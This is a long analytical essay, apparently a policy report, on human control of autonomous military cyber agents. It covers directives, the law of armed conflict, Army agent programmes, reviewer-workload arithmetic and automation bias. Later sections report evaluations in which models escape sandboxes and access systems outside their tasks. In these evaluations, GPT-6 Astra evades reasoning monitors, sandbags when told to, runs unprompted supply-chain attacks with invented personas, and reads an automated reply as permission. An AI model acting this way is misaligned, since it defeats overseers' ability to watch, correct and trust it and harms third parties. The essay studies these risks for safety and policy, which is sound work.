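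They then test how well the agent behaves within the limits, varying the addresses, the attacker and the simulated users, and find no needless disconnections in 300 runs. Even with that result, the agent could still make about seven such mistakes in its next 700 runs. If the barrier lets it disconnect at most two computers per run, those mistakes would affect no more than 14 computers, none of which schedules the cranes.

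The dockyard can reduce the remaining uncertainty by releasing the agent in stages, as the US Army is doing with agents on its own networks. At first the agent might only recommend actions, while staff compare its advice with their own decisions. This removes the gap between simulator and field, because the network and its users are real. Staff could then let the agent disconnect a few unimportant computers, and later more important ones as it completes more runs without mistakes. After a major change to the agent or the network, the agent would go back a stage.

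Staged release can also miss problems. If nobody follows the agent's advice, the trial doesn't show how the network would have responded, and a trial may end before a serious attack occurs. Staged release still provides much better evidence than a simulator score, provided the staff decide beforehand which results would stop the release.

An attacking agent can rarely have a trial like this, because testing it on the enemy's network risks discovery, and the enemy may then repair the weakness the agent depends on. The commander has to decide whether to release the agent with weaker evidence from tests and weaker barriers to contain it. This is a strong reason to require fixed checks before any destructive action, as Stuxnet's developers did, and to leave as little as possible to the agent's own planning.

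## Who has to approve what an agent does, and can they keep up?

Someone has to approve an agent's release, someone may also have to approve its later actions, and someone has to answer for the result. Armed forces have written rules about this for autonomous weapons, but the best-known American rule does not cover software that acts in computer networks.

### The directive that leaves out cyberspace

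The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, set guidelines to reduce the chance of an autonomous weapon attacking a target its operators didn't intend. Its older wording, which the standards catalogue GlobalSpec reproduces, excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations".

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that text but kept the exclusion, which now covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, explained why in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He said that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement to this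 one.

Outsiders can't easily check how well those other policies fill the gap. NSPM-13, a 2018 presidential memorandum on who may approve offensive cyber operations, is classified. A public law requires the defence secretary to notify committees in Congress within 48 hours of the department using a cyber capability as a weapon, but that notice comes after the weapon has acted.

The directive sets strict requirements for the weapons it does cover. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. Testers must test the weapon against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get input from an operator. If developers substantially change its algorithms, targets or surroundings, it needs new approval. These requirements would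 suit a cyber agent well, especially the last, because retraining can change an agent so much.

The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and "appropriate" can mean much less than that. Deleting the cyber exclusion might also change less than it seems, because the directive exempts autonomous weapons from senior approval if they apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. An agent that shuts down a server could qualify.

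The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The cyber exclusion stands unless the update removes it.

NSPM-11 covers AI throughout national security, including cyber agents. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system's operation and outcomes. But the passage that makes commanders accountable concerns free speech, civil liberties and privacy, and doesn't mention attacks on the wrong target. The memorandum also aims to prevent any company from disabling an AI system that the forces depend on. When OpenAI's own model escaped from a sandbox, the company could pause it,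 but an armed force using a vendor's model would itself have to notice the problem and stop the model.

The Pentagon is stricter about AI that writes code. Since 8 September 2026, it has required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule is for development teams, so it is unclear whether it covers an agent that rewrites itself for a new device during a mission, as ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are meant to.

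Rules also need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts by February.

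The survey shows that some project teams had not settled who would watch the system once it was in use. But it covered only ten projects, some of them at an early stage. They included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance, so the survey isn't direct evidence about cyber agents.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

A Pentagon directive can't exempt a weapon from international law, and that law matters more when other limits disappear. The Pentagon has moved to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains. The Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic when the company refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

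The main duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't joined it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

| Duty | What it requires | Why an agent makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at military objectives | A hospital's server can look like a headquarters' server |
| Proportionality | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Nobody can estimate the harm from a plan that the agent hasn't made yet |
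| Precautions | Take feasible steps to verify the target, and stop if it turns out to be civilian | The agent may have the only evidence, and the commander may be out of contact |
| Legal review | Determine before adopting a new weapon whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances | Learning or retraining can change the weapon after the review |

Proportionality is especially hard to hand over to software. It requires weighing harm to civilians against military advantage, and no treaty specifies how much harm a given advantage justifies. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. A developer could have an agent apply a numerical threshold, but someone would have to choose that threshold in advance, for situations nobody has described.

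Legal review is more manageable. The US Air Force has required lawyers to review cyber capabilities since 2011. A lawyer reviewing a weapon like Stuxnet could read the conditions that had to be true before it did damage, but a lawyer reviewing an agent that makes its own plans can examine only its barriers, test record and the orders it will receive. The lawyer could reasonably approve the agent for one network and refuse it for another.

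The duties of distinction and proportionality apply only to attacks during armed conflict. The Tallinn Manual counts a cyber operation as an attack only if it is reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. Its experts disagreed about when a loss of function counts as damage, and most thought that deleting data alone was not damage. An agent could therefore copy or erase large amounts of civilian data without these rules applying.

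In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic question: if the law relies on human reasoning, how can anyone be sure an agent complies when no human is reasoning about its attacks? They also cite research suggesting that AI can sometimes act in the spirit of the law without a human in the loop, and might avoid mistakes that people make under stress. No rule in the table requires a person to approve every step, but the people who plan an attack need enough information to make the judgements the law expects of them.

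### Who answers for an act nobody ordered

States have the clearest responsibility. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their orders, a rule that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. A government whose agent disabled a foreign hospital couldn't escape responsibility by proving that the agent had chosen the target on its own. The victim would still have to establish whose agent it was, and Guarino expected autonomous software to make that harder.

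Criminal responsibility is less certain because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who deliberately sends an agent to attack a hospital is as guilty as one who sends a bomber. If the agent had a good test record and chose the hospital unexpectedly, there may be no crime. A commander could also launch an agent knowing that it might well go wrong, and international courts have differed on whether that kind of recklessness is enough to convict.

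The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But software can't commit a crime or be punished, so the doctrine doesn't settle who is liable for what it does. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the actions of a sufficiently autonomous weapon, and that using one would therefore be unethical.

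The usual reply is that a person still decides to launch the weapon, and that a commander who can't predict an agent well enough shouldn't launch it. This is convincing when one person makes the decision and has the relevant facts, but less so when the decision is spread across many people. Suppose the dockyard's agent cuts off a contractor's server and an ambulance service loses its dispatch system. The officer wrote the limits, other staff accepted the test results, and a developer trained the model, but none of them decided to disconnect an ambulance service.

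### Other governments and the Geneva talks

British and NATO policies cover military AI in general, so their wording applies to cyber agents more readily than the American directive's does. According to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and a wider defence document refers to meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles require appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility.

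In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN-backed talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. The phrase allows a wide range of practice. It covers a person who approves each disconnection and, arguably, one who approves the agent's limits once a month.

More states and campaign groups now want autonomous weapons regulated or banned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Delegates to the Geneva talks on these weapons have worked from a description of weapons combined with other technology that can select and engage a target without human intervention. That wording doesn't plainly exclude software. But the talks belong to a convention on conventional weapons and concern lethal ones, and an agent that stops a port's booking system doesn't fit that scope well. The UN discusses states'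 conduct in cyberspace separately, and neither set of talks has produced a binding rule on how much control people must have over a cyber agent.

### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to create agents for its own work. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, revealed the task force in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). The task force has about eight to ten people, who created and trained agents in roughly 45 days. By August the command had 17 teams of agents searching the Defense Department's network every day, and other agents were playing the attacker in tests.

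The command assigns each agent a job that a human also does, and Eubank said it trains agents to the same standard as people. MeriTalk (2026) reported that by October the command was planning agents for every role in a Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends networks.

The human standard is sensible because it gives the command a familiar measure of skill. But a standard for people may not test the everyday knowledge that RAND researcher William Marcellino thought publicly available AI lacked.

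People check the agents' work daily and retrain the agents when necessary. A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, as Riley Ceder explained in Military Times. This resembles the staged release that would suit the dockyard. But if the command retrains an agent every few days, it may never have a single version that completes 300 clean runs.

Daily checks alone don't support Eubank's statement that all the command's work with agents had a human in the loop. If an agent only searches for intruders and reports what it finds, someone can review the report before anyone acts on it. But if the agent changes settings between checks, that person learns about the change afterwards. Soldiers also watch agents perform routine tasks, which would put a human on the loop for as long as they are watching.

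In August Eubank said that people were responsible for all risk, and that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". In military usage, assuming a risk means knowingly accepting a possible loss and taking responsibility for it. An agent can't do this, but it can create a risk that no person has considered. The command's rule therefore protects the network only if the people who accept the risk know what the agents might do.

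The command has avoided the newest commercial models, partly because of their cost and partly over concerns about AI governance. Test results for those models may therefore be of little use in judging the Army's agents.

#### The case for speed

Eubank argued that agents let the command work much faster. He said an agent could complete in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. He did not describe the task in detail or say how anyone had checked the result, so this is best read as an example chosen to impress.

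If it is accurate, daily checks could also become hard to keep up with. Six months is about 130 working days, so the agent would do 65 days of human work between checks. If checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it by hand, each agent would need six or seven people to check its work. They could check only the conclusions, but then they might miss an early mistake.

Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that fear shouldn't hold back the adoption of AI because hostile groups would use it whatever rules the Army set. This is a good reason to build fast defences, but a weaker reason to remove human approval from actions that can wait.

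### Project Griffin

Project Griffin would give the Army agents that both find intruders and respond to them. It grew out of a Pentagon exercise in which companies considered how to respond to thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports that 15 companies took part, while AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports 14. Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities and chose three areas to pursue, including Griffin.

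The central system is the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. It would take in data from the Army's network sensors and act through existing security tools. Its planned commands fall into seven groups, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to repairing software flaws. The Army wants four controls on it:

| Control | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence thresholds | Administrators set how certain the system must be before it takes a given level of response | The system can be certain about an intruder and ignorant of who else uses the computer |
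| Master kill switch | Stops pending higher-level actions within seconds | Someone has to notice the problem, and completed actions stay completed |
| Undo function | Reverses the commands it sent to security tools | It can't recover work that people lost in the meantime |
| Audit trail | Records every action | Someone has to read it |

These controls are useful, but a confidence threshold should come with a separate limit on how many people a response can affect. The tool at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that would have cut off a whole building had correctly identified the hostile traffic, so a confidence threshold alone might not have stopped it.

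Wayne Sok, an Army product manager, said the Army was responding to threats at human speed but needed to respond at machine speed. He also warned that badly secured agents would give enemies something new to attack. An intruder who took over IRON could use its commands to block friendly computers.

The argument for speed is strongest for actions that staff can easily reverse. A five-minute firewall block could stop an intruder while somebody looks at the evidence. But a faulty patch to a hospital's records server may be hard to undo, and a short delay in patching often does little harm. The Army could let IRON impose the block immediately and require approval for the patch.

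Pugh has acknowledged that legal and policy questions remain about agents that respond on their own. In October he said the Army had received more than 100 submissions and expected to announce awards to two companies on the 16th. He said the companies would work on autonomous response, either within limits set by a human operator or in collaboration with one.

### Do the obstacles reinforce one another?

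Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point think the problem of approval cannot be solved in isolation. They describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can responsibly manage, and trace it through a cycle.

Agents are unreliable, easy to manipulate and hard to understand, so operators don't trust them and organisations delay using them. The delay leaves officials without the experience they need to write good rules, and without those rules nobody can reliably tell legitimate use from misuse. Meanwhile, adversaries adopt the same technology, which puts pressure on defenders to use agents before anyone has fixed the agents' faults.

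The argument is plausible, but it came from three months of weekly discussions among researchers at one military institute, who drew on published work, their own experience and unnamed experts. They did not test whether improving one part of the loop fails when the others stay the same.

Events in 2026 support the last step better than the earlier ones. Army Cyber Command had 17 teams of agents at work about four months after it created the task force, so distrust doesn't seem to have delayed it much. If pressure usually outweighs distrust, the greater danger is that armed forces will gain experience before they have decided who must approve what, rather than that they will never gain it.

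The paper also assumes that adversaries face no comparable constraints. Adversaries may face fewer legal constraints, but they also need to control what their agents do. The operators of GTG-1002 made a few important decisions in each campaign themselves, although no Western rule required them to.

One way out of the loop is a barrier, which lets an organisation use an agent without trusting its judgement. Another is to use incidents at other organisations as evidence for rules, as Army officials could with the Hugging Face intrusion, which they called a reality check. A new rule can keep an unreliable agent away from important systems while developers work on it, though Dotterrer and colleagues are right that the rule won't fix the agent.

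The most practical question is how often people should check what an agent does. Verifying every action removes the agent's speed advantage, but checking too rarely lets errors build up unnoticed.

### Four hundred reviewers, or four

The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Let N be the number of agents, a the consequential actions each takes per hour, f the share of actions that people review, and t the minutes per review. Then:

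reviewers needed = N × a × f × t ÷ 60

For 1,000 agents that each take 12 consequential actions an hour, with two minutes for each review:

1,000 × 12 × 1 × 2 ÷ 60 = 400

That is the number on duty at any moment. A week has 168 hours, so with 40-hour weeks the Army would need 4.2 people for each post, before holidays and illness:

| Share reviewed | Reviews per hour | Reviewers on duty | Staff for cover day and night |
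|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 12,000 | 400 | 1,680 |
| 10 per cent | 1,200 | 40 | 168 |
| 1 per cent | 120 | 4 | 17 |

Even 400 is too few in practice, because requests for review would arrive unevenly and queue up whenever the agents were busy. Even without a queue, each agent would spend 24 minutes of every hour waiting for approval, a delay that an intruder's software would not face.

Reviewing 1 per cent needs only four people, but safety then depends on which 120 actions they review. Suppose one action in 1,000 is seriously wrong, or 12 an hour. Reviewers who check a random 1 per cent will see one of these about every eight hours, while another 99 go ahead.

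A filter can do much better by sending reviewers the most suspicious actions. If it picks out 90 per cent of the wrong ones, reviewers will see about 11 of them an hour, and about 29 a day will still slip past. The reviewers have time for only another 109 actions an hour, so the filter can flag at most 0.9 per cent of the harmless ones. If it flags 3 per cent, the work will take 13 reviewers instead of four. The Swedish range tests showed how easily false alarms can multiply when real work is going on.

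The simplest filter is a fixed list. At the dockyard, it could send a person every action on a crane computer and any action that affects more than two machines. Staff can read and test such a list, but it misses any danger that nobody anticipated. A second language model could check for unusual behaviour and might catch more, but it might also make the same mistakes as the first or be misled by the same planted text.

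Another option is to review plans instead of actions. If each agent submits one plan an hour and a person needs ten minutes to read it, 1,000 agents need 167 reviewers. The reviewer can see how the steps fit together, which is hard when reviewing one action at a time. But the agent may change its plan when it finds something unexpected on the network, and it then has to get another approval or act on the old one.

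### When approval becomes a habit

The calculation assumes that reviewers spot every wrong action they see. If they review every action and one in 1,000 is wrong, a person who handles 30 an hour will see a wrong one about once every 33 hours of work, and "approve" will be the right answer for nearly all the rest.

People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

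Automated advice can make people worse at catching problems. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, those students missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for students without an aid. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments contradicted it.

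Trained professionals have made mistakes similar to those of the students in the laboratory. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. They could intervene, but they had very little time and poor information about the surrounding aircraft. OpenAI's on-call staff had more time in June 2026 but still let the test continue after finding the agents' message board.

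Suppose the four reviewers in the example approve 40 per cent of the bad actions that reach them. The filter still misses about one bad action an hour, but the reviewers now let through another four. A reviewer would therefore have approved most of the bad actions that go ahead. If investigators later asked who was responsible, they would find the name of a person who saw 30 requests that hour and had two minutes for each.

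Explanations from the agent may not help. Dotterrer and colleagues cite studies in which too much explanation overloaded people in high-risk work. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Other changes look more promising. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. An armed force could add fake requests to the queue in the same way and measure its reviewers' error rate. It could also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such measures reduced over-reliance, although people liked them less. They also take time. If each review takes three minutes instead of two, a force that needed 400 reviewers would need 600.

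### Eighty-four days

A reviewer can't reject an action that nobody knows about. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. At the rate used in the reviewer calculation, a single agent working nonstop would take more than 24,000 consequential actions in that time.

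OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the access, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. The second depended on how long people at the company took to investigate and decide whom to tell.

A delay like this would be more dangerous if the agent belonged to an armed force. The affected government might discover the intrusion first and reasonably take it for a deliberate attack. The state that launched the agent could not explain or apologise for something it hadn't noticed, and its promise to keep a human in the loop would be hard to believe. The American rule that officials must notify Congress within 48 hours wouldn't help either, because they can't report a use of a weapon they don't know about.

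Armed forces could shorten the second part of the delay without any advance in AI. Before releasing an agent, they could decide who will contact a foreign government if the agent enters that government's systems by mistake, and how many hours that person has to do it.

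## Does a more capable agent have to be harder to control?

Warning a foreign government quickly would help no matter what kind of agent had gone astray. Tyugu's main conclusion, in his 2012 paper for NATO CCD COE, was that "the more intelligent software becomes the more difficult it will be to control it". He repeated this almost word for word in the abstract of his 2013 paper.

He did not say which aspects of control he meant, and some of his advice conflicts with his conclusion. He wanted developers to improve agents' situation awareness and mentioned artificial intelligence as a way to do it. An agent that understands its surroundings better is more intelligent in any ordinary sense, so his conclusion can't apply to every gain in intelligence.

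### Five parts of control

Control of an agent has at least five parts, and a new model can improve on some while getting worse on others. At the dockyard they might fail like this:

| Part of control | A failure at the dockyard |
|---|---|
| Understanding orders | The agent deletes the intruder's program when the officer wanted it kept as evidence |
| Staying within scope | The agent understands the order but breaks into the contractor's server |
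| Limited reach | Having left its scope, it can stop every crane, when a weaker agent could have stopped one |
| Detection | The staff find out after a week |
| Correction | The officer tells the agent to stop, and it looks for another way to finish |

A rough formula combines them. Let p be the chance that the agent misreads an order or goes beyond it, r the number of hosts it then harms per hour, d the hours until people notice, and s the further hours until it stops:

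expected harm per order = p × r × (d + s)

Here are invented figures for two agents:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that go wrong (p) | 2 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Hosts harmed per hour (r) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Hours until people notice (d) | 1 | 3 |
| Hours until it stops (s) | 1 | 1 |
| Hosts harmed each time | 1 | 20 |
| Expected harm per order | 0.02 hosts | 0.1 hosts |

The newer agent makes a quarter as many mistakes but is expected to do five times as much harm. Over 1,000 orders, the older agent would make about 20 mistakes and harm 20 computers, while the newer one would make 5 and harm 100. A commander would therefore conclude that control had improved if they counted mistakes, but that it had worsened if they counted damaged computers.

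A barrier can reverse the result. If a separate program lets either agent affect at most two hosts per order, the newer agent's expected harm falls to 0.01 hosts, half the older agent's. The more capable agent is then safer, provided it can't get past the barrier.

People may also use an agent more because it works well. Suppose the dockyard gives the older agent 1,000 orders a month and the newer one 10,000. Despite its much lower error rate, the newer agent will make about 50 mistakes a month, compared with about 20 for the older one.

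### Why control might get harder

A weak agent's limitations are a kind of safeguard. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they couldn't get out of their sandbox to post on GitHub, but a more capable one kept looking for a way out and found one after an hour.

A more capable agent can also choose from more plans, because it can carry out longer ones. AISI's simulated attack on a company has 32 steps. With ten possible actions at each step, an agent would have 10³² sequences to choose from. Nearly all of them are useless and a good planner will ignore them, but a tester can't know in advance which ones the agent will find useful.

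Recent models outperform an older one on AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy. The range simulates a company with a hardened network, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI gave each model an objective and left it to develop its own methods. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

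The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports this caution. Astra beat Sol at three levels of difficulty and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that Sol had missed. However, it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any at the highest level.

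GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, a long time for an agent to work without correction. AISI reports that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Longer missions can cancel out a large improvement in care. Suppose an older agent leaves its scope once in 1,000 actions, on average, and a mission takes 100 actions. The chance that it does so at least once is:

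1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

A newer agent might be ten times as careful per action but work for 10,000 actions:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The calculation is too simple because it assumes that each action carries the same independent risk, whereas an agent may leave its scope mainly when it gets stuck. But it shows why a commander needs to know the failure rate per mission as well as per action.

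Greater capability can also shorten a mission. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours for the same network, and the cost of a successful run fell from $429 to $168. An agent that finishes sooner spends less time unsupervised, but its supervisors have 27 fewer hours to notice a mistake, and the lower cost may lead them to launch many more agents.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Supervisors of language-model agents have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act. That reasoning was never a complete record, but a monitor, usually a second model, could search it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), acknowledges that this monitoring works less well for Astra than for Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra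 to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

The news site Forkast reports that a score for how well a model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. It also reports that when testers told the models to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's.

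Those figures are for a model that was told to hide its reasoning, so they don't show that Astra does this in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. A monitor that also checks the agent's actions has more evidence to use.

A moderate drop in the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch can outweigh a real improvement in an agent's behaviour. If an agent misbehaves in 2 per cent of its runs and monitors catch 90 per cent of those cases, 0.2 per cent of all runs involve undetected misbehaviour. If its successor misbehaves in only 1 per cent of runs but monitors catch just half of those cases, the undetected share rises to 0.5 per cent.

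Commanders would have no reason to tell an agent to hide its reasoning from them, but an enemy might plant that instruction in a file the agent reads. On an air-gapped network, the instruction would make little difference, because the agent can't send its reasoning to anyone during the mission.

### Why control might get easier

A more capable agent should be better at working out what its commander means. The officer's order to neutralise the threat at the dockyard had 18 possible readings, and an agent that knows what dockyards, contractors and evidence are is more likely to choose the right one.

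A more capable agent can also get better at telling its commander's orders from everyone else's. In OpenAI's tests, Sol resisted instructions planted in outside material 96.23 per cent of the time and Astra 99.79 per cent, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used a harder set of attacks. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers had an estimated 27 per cent chance of success against Sol and 8.5 per cent against Astra. This is a large improvement, but an enemy in wartime would make more than 15 attempts.

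Astra also reported on its own work more honestly than Sol. When OpenAI gave the models tasks that called for a search tool but disabled the tool, Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tempt models to mislead, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often. Honest reports help a commander notice mistakes sooner, even if the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

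Simple software has also been hard to control. The worms that nobody could recall were much less intelligent than any agent of 2026. Stuxnet was more elaborate than the Morris worm and, as Fanelli and Conti showed, far more selective in what it damaged.

This is good evidence that simplicity doesn't guarantee control, but weaker evidence about whether intelligence helps. Morris could have given his worm a working stop order without making it more intelligent, and Stuxnet's restraint came from fixed checks rather than intelligence.

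### The September 2026 simulation

The most direct evidence for Tyugu's conclusion comes from a test AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The test used a simulated internet, so no real systems were at risk, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block cyber attacks. AISI checked whether the models would carry out supply-chain attacks without being asked to. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

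According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the still older GPT-5.5. It invented people to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the models to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

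OpenAI noted that AISI had identified vague rules on internet access as a possible cause of the July incident, which is why the rewritten instructions matter. Clearer instructions did not completely solve the problem in September.

The percentages combine how often a model starts an attack with how often it completes one. Suppose Sol and Astra each started an attack in 30 per cent of runs. If Sol completed about 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra about 97 per cent, the results would be 6.3 and 29.2 per cent, even though both started attacks equally often. A difference in completion rates probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models. A completed attack does the target's owner the same damage either way, but the distinction matters to developers, because training a model to stay in scope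 won't help much if the real change is in its ability to complete attacks outside that scope.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models, Sol and GPT-5.5, never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person might also read "use your best judgement" as a yes, so the test doesn't show what Astra would have done if someone had refused. But it suggests that asking for permission is a weak safeguard when nobody is there to answer. An armed force could easily fix this part of the problem by making the automatic reply "no".

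AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra may have attacked because it detected signs that no real people would be hurt, in which case the true attack rate would be lower. AISI still thought it possible that the model would attempt the same attack outside a simulation.

### OpenAI's tests point the other way

OpenAI's own comparison found that Astra kept to its limits much better than Sol. The company ran these tests without the safeguards that surround its products:

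| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol, per cent | GPT-6 Astra, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning or access restriction blocks a work task | Looking for a way round it | 64 | 19 |
| A second model refuses a risky command | Retrying it or getting round the refusal | 5 | 0 |
| A very hard hacking task has a planted shortcut outside the target | Mounting a substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4 | 0 |
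| A message board carries improper instructions | Following them | 52 | 0 |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Causing unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| The same work, with rules about when to ask first | Causing unintended harm | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The refusal test is the best evidence of whether the models accept correction. Sol's usual failure was to retry much the same command, but in 0.3 per cent of runs it exploited gaps in the system that was supposed to stop it. Astra accepted every refusal. OpenAI wrote the test after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have been trained on it. But refusing a command is a small correction compared with ordering an agent to abandon a mission.

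Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out independent findings like AISI's, although the system card described them. The omission made Astra look better behaved than the full evidence suggests, but OpenAI's measurements and the independent findings could both be accurate.

One possible explanation is that the limits were clearer in some tests than in others. In OpenAI's refusal and warning tests, the model was told that it shouldn't proceed. In AISI's simulation, Astra asked a question and got a reply it could interpret as it liked. A model might respect an explicit "no" and still take advantage of a vague answer.

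Astra may also have learned some specific lessons better than the general rule. It had no failures on the hacking test with a planted shortcut or the message-board test. These tests resemble the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents attacked infrastructure outside their tasks and took instructions from one another. Astra did worse than its predecessors on AISI's simulation, which more closely resembles the July attempt by Anthropic's Mythos 5 to get malicious code into an open-source project.

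OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to reproduce the Hugging Face incident or to target the shortcut test, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. The improvement was smaller in its broadest comparison, a simulation of more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, where Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. Halving the rate of misbehaviour is valuable, but doubling Astra's reach would be enough to return the expected harm to its earlier level.

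### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back in late September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

OpenAI judged the model against its own standard, so the decision doesn't establish that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra. It does show that a newer model may not be as obedient as its developer wants. It also suggests that OpenAI could measure the problem before release, which is encouraging for any armed force that would have to do the same.

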